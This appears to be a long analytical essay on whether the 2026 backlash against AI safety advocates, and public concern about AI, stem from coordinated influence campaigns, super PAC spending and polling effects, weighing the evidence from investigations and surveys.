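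Two investigations by Model Republic are the most direct attempts to find out whether such a campaign exists. Model Republic is published by the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors the AI industry and campaigns for AI safety. Like most of the groups the Stanford Review investigated, the Midas Project depends on donors. It has as much interest in finding a conspiracy among the accusers as the Review had in finding one among the people who warn about AI risk. So its work deserves the same questions about how the investigators chose whom to look at and whether the evidence would look different if there were no campaign.

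### Ten thousand posts

Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, published the first investigation, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), on 25 September 2026. He wanted to know who was attacking AI safety advocates after Coxon's resignation. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and pick out dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary.

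People had long made versions of these arguments, but by Johnston's count all nine became much more common after 8 September. He thinks Amodei's essay, which proposed outside evaluators, explains the sudden interest in METR.

Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the industry or the government. They included the political groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, Andreessen Horowitz, the White House, the podcast Sacks co-hosts, and Alliance for the Future, a dark-money group that opposes regulation. But Johnston also found heavy posting by people with no known ties, such as Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, the self-styled Health Ranger. A few, such as Jim Stewartson, were on the left and dismissed the warnings as industry hype. Johnston concludes that the accusation applies just as much to the accusers as to the people they accuse.

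He is right that many of the loudest accusers have a financial or political interest in the outcome. But most of those he names posted as themselves. Readers know that Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI and that the White House is not an independent commentator. Their posts are ordinary advocacy, as was the July letter from lab employees.

The rise after 8 September is weak evidence of coordination. Coxon's thread was so widely read that anyone with an opinion on AI safety had a reason to post that week. If attacks on METR rose sixfold both among accounts with industry ties and among accounts without them, the news would be enough to explain both increases. The accounts with ties would look more suspicious if they took up each new argument within hours of one another and well before anyone else. Johnston mapped how often each account posted on each topic every day, so he could at least begin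 to check this.

Johnston also has no comparison group. Like the Stanford Review, he picked people on one side and then looked for their ties, so he can't show that industry ties are more common among them than among other accounts that post about AI. His keyword search can easily miss people who make the accusation in other words, including academics who have accused the labs of hype since 2023. He did report the accounts that didn't fit his theory, which the Review mostly did not.

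In an earlier inquiry, Model Republic found a shared mistake in posts against the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to give Congress a say over exports of advanced chips. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, seven accounts claimed that the bill "strips Trump" of power, and two misspelled "AI" with a lowercase L in place of the capital I. Few people would make that error independently, so the two probably copied from the same text, which makes the error better evidence of coordination than a shared opinion. It doesn't show that anyone paid them, and the posts were about chips, not about whether AI is dangerous.

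### Tracing the links

The second investigation, which Philip Dowdell published on 16 November, has much better evidence. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* starts from the links in the influencers' posts. Clicking one took readers first to an address at mycreator.studio, which carried a code for the influencer and the campaign, then almost instantly to the article. Websites routinely track where their visitors come from, but here a third party was tracking them, which makes sense if somebody is paying influencers by the click.

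Dowdell connects mycreator.studio to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that works with right-wing influencers, in two ways. In 2021, links from another web address, exc.to, were passing through mycreator.studio, and *WIRED* identified exc.to as Urban Legend's in 2022. Many of the links also end at pages whose addresses list "urban_legend" as the source of the visit.

The firm pays influencers for "conversions", such as clicks, sign-ups or donations, according to the terms in an archived copy of its software from December 2023. One influencer who had shared more than a hundred of these links also invited her followers to become paid influencers and gave them a referral link to the firm.

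Dowdell found over 8,000 posts with such links, most of them unrelated to AI. The posts included at least two dozen campaigns about AI, each promoting a different web page. More than 80 influencers took part in these campaigns. The most common themes were that Anthropic and OpenAI are "woke" and that the Trump administration is right about chip exports, including the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Some of the articles attacked "AI doomers", and only three favoured caution about AI. TechRadar's *Days after Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigned, journalists unearth covert influence operation* mentions about 6,000 more posts with other kinds of campaign links.

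Some of the articles also look like paid work. The website Trending Politics filed four of its five articles in these campaigns as sponsored. Upward News, which sells advertisements written as editorials, ran an unsigned piece praising the chip sales. The first Urban Legend link to it appeared within two and a half hours.

Most of the influencers' posts gave no sign that anyone had paid for them. If the payments were real, this was hidden sponsorship, like the deal Sabine Hossenfelder says she refused. Because she refused, there is no video to examine, but Urban Legend's links are public, so others can follow them. The links are also stronger evidence than there is about Coxon's publicity. For that, Pirate Wires had unnamed sources and, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*, an email in which DEY. tried to book him for an interview on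 9 September.

The payments are still an inference, because a tracking link suggests that an influencer had joined a programme that pays for clicks but doesn't show how much she earned from a post, if anything. Urban Legend declined to comment. According to Cybernews' *80+ influencers paid to promote Nvidia sales in China*, a new redirect address appeared after the Midas Project sent the firm its findings, and the influencers' new links went through it the next day. Cybernews interprets this as an attempt to hide evidence. Whatever the motive, the change makes the connection to Urban Legend more convincing, since an unrelated company would have had no reason to react.

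Nobody has shown who the clients were, although one post called itself an advertisement and named Build American AI, the nonprofit in Leading the Future's network. Several campaigns promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, a senior policy adviser at Innovation Council Action, which has links to Sacks. The group is therefore a plausible client, but this isn't proof. Nvidia would have benefited from several campaigns, including one that shared an interview with Jensen Huang, who resigned as its chief executive days before the investigation came out. But Cybernews says there is no conclusive link to the company, and others also wanted the chip sales to go ahead.

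Several clients were probably involved. OpenAI's president is one of the main donors to Leading the Future, so it would be odd for that network to pay people to call OpenAI woke. Urban Legend also sometimes runs campaigns that conflict with one another. Its invoices would show who paid for what.

### Build American AI

In other cases the funder is known. In spring 2026 *WIRED* reported that Build American AI was behind a two-part influencer campaign. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* summarises the report. In the first part, influencers who normally post about family life or productivity praised American AI. Some labelled the posts as advertisements, but viewers couldn't always tell who had paid. The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, a Russian account of the same story, reports that one influencer with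 1.4 million followers later edited her post to name Build American AI.

In the second part, marketing agencies offered influencers $5,000 for each TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat. In a suggested script, the speaker says she has just learned that China is trying to overtake America, and that it might get hold of her children's personal data. A network whose allies accuse others of fearmongering was therefore buying videos meant to frighten parents. OpenAI and Palantir both said that, as companies, they had not funded Build American AI.

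Build American AI also claimed more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that it had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements asking people for their contact details, or about a dollar per name. These people did sign up, presumably because they liked the idea of beating China, but clicking on an advertisement takes little commitment, and calling them a grassroots movement is misleading.

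The worst allegation concerns two accounts on X. Lorenz and Johnston's *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets* describes an account called "Doomers are dumb", which appeared ten days after Build American AI filed its founding papers in July 2025. In October it began posting constantly about AI, on the same day that a second account, "Jonathan Doomer", started posting about AI. Jonathan Doomer said he had quit his job to warn people about the technology, and the two accounts began arguing with each other.

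Those dates could be a coincidence, but according to the newsletter Obsolete, Lorenz and Johnston connected Build American AI to both accounts. If they are right, the same people staged both sides of the quarrel and invented the man warning about AI. The accusers' side would then be responsible for astroturfing and for a literal hoax about AI risk.

Obsolete also reports that Johnston had caught Build American AI paying a contractor that used AI-generated "journalists" to smear critics of the industry. Leading the Future acknowledged that an outside vendor had used the platform, but said it hadn't known, which may well be true, and that it had ended the vendor's contract.

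Nobody has documented anything this deceptive by a group that warns about AI. This may be partly because Johnston, who has done most of the research, campaigns for AI safety and is less likely to investigate such groups.

### Two networks of political money

Political spending is easier to trace, because super PACs report to the Federal Election Commission. Two networks dominated AI spending in the 2026 midterms.

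Leading the Future, a super PAC network launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among the largest donors. Joe Lonsdale, the investor Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity gave money too. The network has one super PAC for Republicans, American Mission, and one for Democrats, Think Big.

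Public First started a few months later to oppose it and also has an arm for each party. Its central nonprofit, Public First Action, said it had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave $20 million of that. Amodei also gave $1 million himself.

Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic has given the nonprofit millions of dollars on condition that it doesn't spend them on elections. The condition may matter less than it seems to, because if Anthropic's money covers the nonprofit's research and staff, the nonprofit can spend more of its other money on campaigns.

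Public First looks worse than its opponent, Leading the Future, on disclosure. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* points out that Leading the Future's super PAC names all its donors. Public First gets much of its money through the nonprofit, which doesn't have to name its donors. So up to $60 million of the $80 million came from people the public mostly can't identify. They may be the same donors who openly fund AI safety research, but voters shouldn't have to guess. Build American AI can hide its donors too, but Leading the Future doesn't rely on it to influence elections.

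| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules that override state laws | Stricter safeguards |
| Best-known donors | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Anthropic, Amodei |
| Who funds its election spending | Disclosed | Mostly undisclosed |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

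The spending figures and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Other counts are lower. Stan cites a tracker's count of $79 million in spending by AI super PACs on House and Senate races. Part of the difference is that the networks also spent on state races, and Public First's own total may include other things.

Groups also tend to announce more than they spend. Leading the Future initially said it had $140 million committed. Innovation Council Action, led by Trump's longtime adviser Taylor Budowich, promised $100 million. But when Transformer's reporters checked election records during the primaries for *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?*, the super PAC they expected to be spending the money seemed to have disappeared. A spokesperson said that reports of the group's spending were accurate and had never been about that super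 PAC. As a nonprofit, the group can spend money in ways that don't appear in those records, so it is impossible to say how much of the $100 million exists.

On these figures, the side that wants stricter AI rules spent slightly more on the midterms than the side that doesn't. This makes it hard to argue that industry money kept the warnings from being heard, and equally hard to portray the accusers as ordinary people opposing a rich lobby, as Sankar did in his essay against effective altruism.

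### What the money bought

The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He came second. The spending against him was probably meant to warn other legislators, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future also lost support because of the race. Brockman had given it $25 million earlier in the year, but after the race he dropped plans to give the same again because many OpenAI employees objected. Conway said in October that he wouldn't donate again.

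Leading the Future's candidates for Congress won far more often than Public First's, mostly because it picked many in safe seats who would have won without its support. Sledge calculated in late October that the two networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections.

Leading the Future did badly in competitive races. Estimates of its network's spending in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, range from $4.1 million to $4.8 million. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and she lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Republicans the network backed in Montana and North Carolina also lost.

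The morning after the election, White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races in which AI or cryptocurrency groups had spent money. The side they supported lost nine. Most of the money spent on the losing side came from the cryptocurrency industry, which spent over $64 million on a single Senate race in Ohio. Public First also had losses, mainly among the Republicans it supported, but it helped elect Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote major AI laws in Colorado and California.

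Smaller groups also spent money on elections. Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger AI rules, spent more than $1 million against a Democrat in California and a Republican in Montana. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that both candidates lost.

Some politicians did not side with the donors who funded their support. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. Public First Action had also featured Donalds in a $15 million project to support Republicans who back limits on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. Ben McAdams of Utah, another of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, said after winning that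 AI could cure cancer but "could also destroy our kids".

Spending that doesn't change a politician's mind can still be worthwhile, because stopping a bill takes fewer votes than passing one. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, said after the election that no AI regulation could pass without 60 votes in the Senate.

This evidence shows who wants which laws, but not what anyone believes about the danger. Hunt's statement treated the safety of the frontier labs as a legitimate goal, which someone who thought the danger was a hoax would be unlikely to do. A donor could think AI might be catastrophic and still prefer one federal law to fifty state ones. Brockman may be such a donor, since his chief executive signed the extinction statement in 2023. Leading the Future's account on X joined the attacks that Johnston collected, so the network promoted the accusation at least a little. But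 nobody has shown that it spent a significant part of its money on this.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI had a similar suspicion about its own critics. Musk was suing the company for allegedly abandoning its nonprofit mission, and several nonprofits also objected to its restructuring plans. OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or testify, to Encode AI and six other groups, asking for their communications about Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. It also asked Encode about its support for SB 53.

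*Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports the explanation from OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who said that the groups' opposition had raised questions about who was funding them and whether they were coordinating. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in the case.

The nonprofits denied that Musk was behind them. Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena and that the group had no communications with Musk to hand over. Johnston, who also received a subpoena, said that if OpenAI had asked whether Musk funded him, he would have said he wished Musk did. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a safety nonprofit that did not get a subpoena, told Zeff that OpenAI was trying to intimidate its critics. He pointed out that many people in AI safety are highly critical of Musk's own company. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's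 head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great".

It wasn't absurd to suspect that a rival was paying for criticism, and a company in a lawsuit may ask for relevant documents. The questions about SB 53 are harder to defend. Encode's views on a state transparency law have little to do with whether Musk had a good case, and a small nonprofit might hesitate to support the next bill if it meant paying lawyers. Kwon's reasoning was also weak. Several groups opposed the restructuring at the same time as Musk, but OpenAI had just announced it, so critics had an obvious reason to speak up then.

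The episode also affects how far to trust Model Republic's findings, because Johnston has a personal grievance against OpenAI and has since spent much of his time investigating a political network that its president helps to fund. His evidence should therefore be judged without assuming he is impartial. The tracking links are still good evidence, because anyone can check them. His judgement of which accounts belonged to a "campaign" is more open to doubt.

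### Tobacco and oil

People who think the attacks on AI safety are an industry campaign sometimes compare them to what tobacco and oil companies did. In January 1954, American cigarette makers published a statement in hundreds of newspapers denying that anyone had proved smoking caused lung cancer, and announced their own research committee. A tobacco executive wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product". Geoffrey Supran and colleagues showed in *Science* in 2023 that Exxon's scientists had predicted global warming fairly accurately from the late 1970s. Over the same period, the company publicly stressed how uncertain the science was.

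Some of the methods resemble those used in earlier disputes over tobacco and climate science. In the 1990s Philip Morris paid for a National Smokers Alliance that claimed millions of members, much as Build American AI claims half a million. Critics of climate science also accused researchers of exaggerating to win grants, and people now make a similar accusation against AI safety researchers.

But the case against the tobacco and oil companies depends on internal documents, many of which came out through lawsuits, showing that the companies knew about the harm they publicly questioned. Nobody has found similar documents from Andreessen, Horowitz or Nvidia, who may simply believe that the danger is small. The evidence about the danger itself is also different. By the 1960s doctors had studied many thousands of smokers, whereas loss of control over AI has not happened yet, and plenty of researchers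 doubt that it will, though nobody is paying them to doubt it.

The AI industry is also divided in a way the tobacco industry wasn't. Some AI companies tell the public that their product might kill everyone, and some fund candidates who promise to restrict it. No cigarette maker was doing either in 1954.

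## What makes the public worry about AI?

The broadest measure of public concern about AI barely changed between 2023 and the summer of 2026, while political spending on AI rose from very little to more than a hundred million dollars. If campaigners had created the concern, it should have grown as they spent more. Most Americans were uneasy well before the warnings of September 2026, and more of them feared for jobs than for the survival of humanity. The warnings probably raised salience, meaning how much people care about AI rather than what they think of it.

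### Concern before September 2026

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Its *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives the share of each party who are more concerned than excited, counting independents with the party they lean towards.

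| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| 2022 | 38% | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 51% | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 (June) | 52% | 49% | 56% |

The only big rise in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The pause letter and the extinction statement appeared in that period, but most people also first heard of ChatGPT then, and the survey can't separate their effects. Concern has been flat since. A campaign might have kept it from falling as people got used to the technology, but clearly didn't raise it further.

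Many people also feared for humanity before either text appeared. In a Monmouth University poll published in February 2023, 55% were at least somewhat worried that AI could one day threaten the existence of the human race, up from 44% in 2015. Films may have contributed to this fear. A Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) brought up *The Terminator* and said that "people relate to that", though his own main worry was self-driving trucks.

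The national figure stayed flat after 2023 because the parties moved in opposite directions. Concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while moderates in both parties hardly changed. People who follow politics closely may have been taking cues from their own side, since Trump had embraced the AI industry. Pew didn't test that explanation, but a campaign to frighten the whole country would be unlikely to leave conservative Republicans less concerned than before.

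### Jobs, bills and extinction

The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, and Democrats again accounted for the increase. Fewer people fear for their own job. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers told Gallup that technology could make their job obsolete, up from 20% a year earlier.

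Other polls also find that more people think AI harms society than think it harms them personally. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reports that in April 2026, 56% of voters said AI hurts job creation and 63% said it hurts privacy, but only 30% said it hurts their own lives. In October, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society, while half said it was good for them personally.

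This gap is some of the better evidence that news and campaigns affect opinion, because people who judged only from their own experience would be less gloomy. It is still weak evidence, because people often think crime or the economy is worse in the country than where they live, even without a campaign to persuade them. It is also sensible to enjoy a chatbot and worry about what it will do to other people's jobs.

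People have more direct experience of misinformation. In a survey after the November elections, more than seven in ten voters in Connecticut, New York and New Jersey said they were concerned about misleading political content made with AI, and over half believed they had seen AI content during the campaign. WSHU's *Poll finds voters concerned about AI-altered political content* (2026) reports that slightly more Republicans than Democrats were concerned.

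Data centres are another source of public concern. In June, Birnbaum and Allison's *Data centres to deepfakes* traced much of the resentment of AI to the spread of data centres across the country and to electricity bills. Quinnipiac University found in September that nearly three-quarters of voters opposed a data centre in their own community, including 55% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats (WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026)). In a 2025 Quinnipiac poll, 72% of opponents cited the cost of electricity as a reason, according to EIN Presswire's *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the 2026 U.S. Elections* (2026). People can notice higher bills without a campaign, though a campaign can persuade them to blame AI.

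The best evidence that this worry was spontaneous comes from Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster who runs the firm Cygnal. He said that in late 2025 he began to notice people in his focus groups complaining about AI or data centres without being asked, and the others joining in with harsher complaints. This was months before Coxon resigned and before the Future of Life Institute announced its advertising campaign. World Journal's *選民對AI焦慮成候選人聚焦政見* (2026), a Chinese-language report on voters' anxiety about AI, includes his account, which comes from *The Washington Post*.

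None of these surveys measures worry about children, which that campaign appeals to, so they can't show whether it worked.

Extinction ranks well down the list of public worries about AI, even after the September warnings. An ABC News/*Washington Post*/Ipsos poll in October asked people to rate several possible consequences of AI, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports the share who saw a "high risk" of each.

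| Possible consequence | High risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% |
| People lose the ability to make decisions without AI | 62% |
| Economic inequality grows | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

A third of the country is still a lot of people, but if a campaign about extinction had created the public's worry, extinction would probably not rank last. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found something similar when people were asked to choose. Fifty-two per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents harming it on their own.

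### What Blue Rose measured

Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works mainly for Democrats, tracks how important people consider AI compared with other issues. It uses a method called MaxDiff, in which each respondent sees a few issues at a time and picks the most and least important. The firm combines these choices into a ranking. These questions are harder to answer carelessly than a question about whether AI is important, because respondents can't call every issue important.

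In January 2026, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance among 8,559 respondents, although its importance had risen more than any other issue's over the previous year (Blue Rose Research (2026)). In March it ranked 30th of 40, and its importance was still rising fastest, according to Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), which the firm produced for a climate advocacy coalition.

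Johnston cites Blue Rose polling which suggested that, after Coxon resigned, the salience of AI rose more in a week than it had in the past year. That is easy to believe, given how many people saw the thread, but comparing the two rises doesn't show how important AI had become. An issue that starts around 30th can rise many places and still rank far below prices and healthcare.

In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), ITIF, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, accuses Blue Rose of presenting Democratic messaging as research. It notes that a Blue Rose report on AI and the cost of living ends by identifying the rhetoric that "increases support for Democrats". This is a good reason to distrust the firm's favourite slogans, but it matters less for the ranking. If the firm's sample or wording favours AI, it presumably did so before September too, so the bias would mostly cancel out when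 comparing one week with the next.

Other polls from the period suggest that AI remained a minor issue for most voters. In September, *The New York Times* and Siena University asked voters which issue mattered most to their vote. Eleven people out of more than 1,500 named AI or data centres, which is less than 1% and similar to the figures for education or gun policy. *La influencia de la IA en las elecciones de Estados Unidos*, in the Uruguayan newspaper *El País*, adds that only 82% had a view on which party would handle AI better, compared with 97% for immigration. However, the pollsters had finished the questionnaire before most of the uproar, and asking only for the most important issue can miss one that has become much more important to people but does not rank first.

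Later surveys are a better check on whether the effect lasted. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) reports that half of the 5,062 adults surveyed from 28 September to 4 October were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, compared with 73% for the price of food and consumer goods and 74% for petrol and energy. Half is a lot for such a new issue, and slightly more than the 48% who were very concerned about people being unable to find work. In early October, though, inflation was the issue that reached a new high in YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026).

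Candidates seem to have taken more interest in AI than voters did. *The Washington Post* looked at 1,200 campaign websites and found mentions of AI or data centres in nearly 40% of races, according to World Journal. Candidates may have expected the issue to grow, or they may have read polls like Quinnipiac's, in which about seven in ten voters preferred a candidate who wanted stricter guardrails. But Quinnipiac asked voters specifically about AI, so its poll shows which side they take, not whether they would have thought of AI when voting.

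### Who are the 63%?

The most quoted number of that month comes from a poll that Politico commissioned from Public First, a London research firm (not the American political network of the same name). It surveyed 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September. Politico's headline finding was that 63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks this down by answer and by 2024 vote.

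| Answer | All | Right | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Significant risk | 20% | 17% | 26% |
| Moderate risk | 26% | 27% | 29% |
| Total | 63% | 61% | 72% |

"Moderate" was the most popular of these answers, and somebody who had never thought about the question might well pick it. Without it, the total is 37%, close to the 33% who told ABC's pollsters in October that the risk of extinction was high.

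The 17% who say AI will almost certainly destroy humanity probably don't all believe it. If they did, few would keep paying into a pension. Some people also click through online surveys without reading the questions. When Pew tested this in 2022, 12% of adults under 30 in one opt-in online survey said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

Forlini cites the 63% as a sign that anti-AI feeling grew after the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism, but the poll can't show that because its fieldwork began the day before Trump's posts and ended the day after them. Measuring growth would also require an earlier poll with the same question.

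Earlier polls with similar questions give very different figures. In 2023, 43% told YouGov they were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction, as Roussel and colleagues note. In December 2025, 77% told YouGov they were concerned that AI could pose a risk to humanity, according to EIN Presswire. In March 2026, 52% of voters told Fox News' pollsters they were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. At the end of September 2026, 73% told Quinnipiac University Poll they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Wording probably explains much of the variation, because "risk to humanity" is vague and "somewhat concerned" is an easy answer to give. But at least one poll taken before the warnings found as much concern as any taken after them.

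Quinnipiac did repeat one question from its March poll. In late September, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, which the pollsters called little changed. General opinion of AI was therefore about the same after the loudest month of warnings so far.

### How the question changes the answer

Three polls from the same few weeks measured public support for slowing AI development, and a campaigner could truthfully cite them to claim the support of either about half or about three-quarters of the country. In Politico's poll, 48% wanted to pause the development of more advanced models and 31% wanted it to continue. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64% said AI was developing too fast. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 77% chose one of the two most restrictive, with 30% wanting companies to stop developing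 powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety and 47% wanting them to slow down.

The answers a poll offers affect its results, even for simple questions. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) reports that 68% of registered voters were more concerned than excited about AI in May. Pew's figure a month later was 52%, but Pew lets people say they are equally concerned and excited, and 37% did. Veleonis is a consultancy that sells advice on public opinion, so it benefits if companies think they have a problem with the public.

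Some people agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out. In a 1970s experiment, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked one group whether they agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and asked another group whether they agreed with the opposite. Nearly 60% of each group agreed.

Advocates' polls deserve suspicion, but the results of two polls on AI look similar to those of other pollsters. One, for Guardrails Action, which campaigns for strict AI rules, asked more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio whether AI could eventually pose a risk to the survival of humanity. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reports that between 60% and 65% agreed. The question's format and the sponsor might both have inflated the figure, but Politico, which has no obvious stake in the answer,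 got 63% using a graded scale. The other poll, by the Future of Life Institute, found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work for the institute, say that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated this finding.

A harder problem is that people with no opinion still answer polls. In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people about the Public Affairs Act, which did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion. Most people have spent little time thinking about superintelligence, though it isn't fictitious in the way the Act was. A worry that lasts only the ten seconds it takes to answer would look the same in all of these polls as one that keeps people awake.

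### Did "hoax" divide the parties?

In March 2026, Trump's political base was more worried about an AI takeover than voters overall. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports that 58% of Republicans, 61% of MAGA supporters and 63% of very conservative voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would take control of humans, compared with 52% of all voters.

By the autumn, Democrats were more worried than Republicans. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans surveyed from 18 to 21 September called the risks of AI very serious. In ABC's October poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

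The word "hoax" may not have caused this reversal. These polls asked different questions, and in Politico's poll people on the left were already more worried while Trump was still posting. Democrats had also been the more negative party on AI in general for months. In an NBC News poll that overlapped with the Fox poll, 56% of Democrats viewed AI negatively and 20% positively, while Republicans split evenly at 33% each (Newsmax's *Poll* (2026)). Republicans' fear of a takeover may have fallen to match their growing comfort with AI, and that change may have started before September.

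The poll taken closest to the posts shows little sign that Republicans followed Trump at once. *Trump and AI* (2026), a page of results with no named sponsor, reports an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September. Asked what they prioritised in AI, 73% of Republicans chose safety and 18% innovation, compared with 80% and 10% of Democrats. Among Republicans, 77% approved of Trump's job performance, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy, and 42% weren't sure. "Safety" is an easy word to choose, so the first result probably overstates how much Republicans wanted restrictions. The approval figures are better evidence, because they show that many Republicans who supported Trump in general had not yet made up their minds about him on AI.

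Republicans and Democrats still agreed on much in October. The Los Angeles Times reported that about eight in ten adults, including most Republicans, told the AP and NORC it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half of Republicans and three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast. Trump's word may have widened an existing gap, but it did not persuade most of his voters that there was nothing to worry about.

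### Experiments

These polls can't show whether Trump's statements change people's views of AI risk, but an experiment could. It would tell a random half of the respondents that Trump calls the danger a hoax, then compare their answers with the other half's. Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope did this with other issues in 2017 and found that Republicans became more likely to support a policy, even a liberal one, when they learned that Trump supported it. This suggests that a sustained campaign by Trump against AI warnings could change Republicans' views much more than his first few posts did.

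Something similar happened on a small scale when a survey linked an AI policy to Bernie Sanders. In June 2026, Verasight (2026) surveyed 1,690 adults and found that 69% supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund, compared with 64% when the question tied the policy to Sanders. If Verasight gave each version to a random half of the sample, the true effect could be anywhere from under one percentage point to more than nine. Either way, the link to Sanders didn't put off most people who liked the idea.

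Warnings can cause some worry. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, alarming headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, at least for a few minutes. How much worry warnings cause is harder to say, but research on political advertising suggests the effect may be small. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck combined 59 experiments with 34,000 participants and 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign. On average, watching one advertisement changed people's opinion of a candidate by about 0.05 on a five-point scale.

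An advertisement about AI could well have a larger effect than that. Almost everyone had an opinion of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton in 2016, whereas nearly a fifth of voters in the *Times*/Siena poll couldn't say which party they preferred on AI. People with weak opinions are easier to persuade, though it's also easier to change their minds back.

If the labs are running a campaign to frighten people, public distrust of their leaders should also make it less persuasive. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In Veleonis' survey, voters viewed Amodei unfavourably by 33 points and Altman by 51. In a Verasight survey, 43% said that rules proposed by AI companies are meant to benefit the companies rather than protect the public, which is close to Sacks's accusation of capture. Many Americans evidently believe both that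 the companies are self-interested and that the technology is dangerous.

### Other countries

Politico's poll also covered Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, with more than 2,000 people in each country. According to Irta Fax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report, between 55% and 65% in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and between 45% and 51% wanted a pause. The US figures, 63% and 48%, are within these ranges.

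More Americans held the most extreme view. In the United States, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, compared with an average of 12% across all six countries, so the other five must average about 11%. American campaigns may account for some of that difference, or Americans may be more inclined to expect the end of the world.

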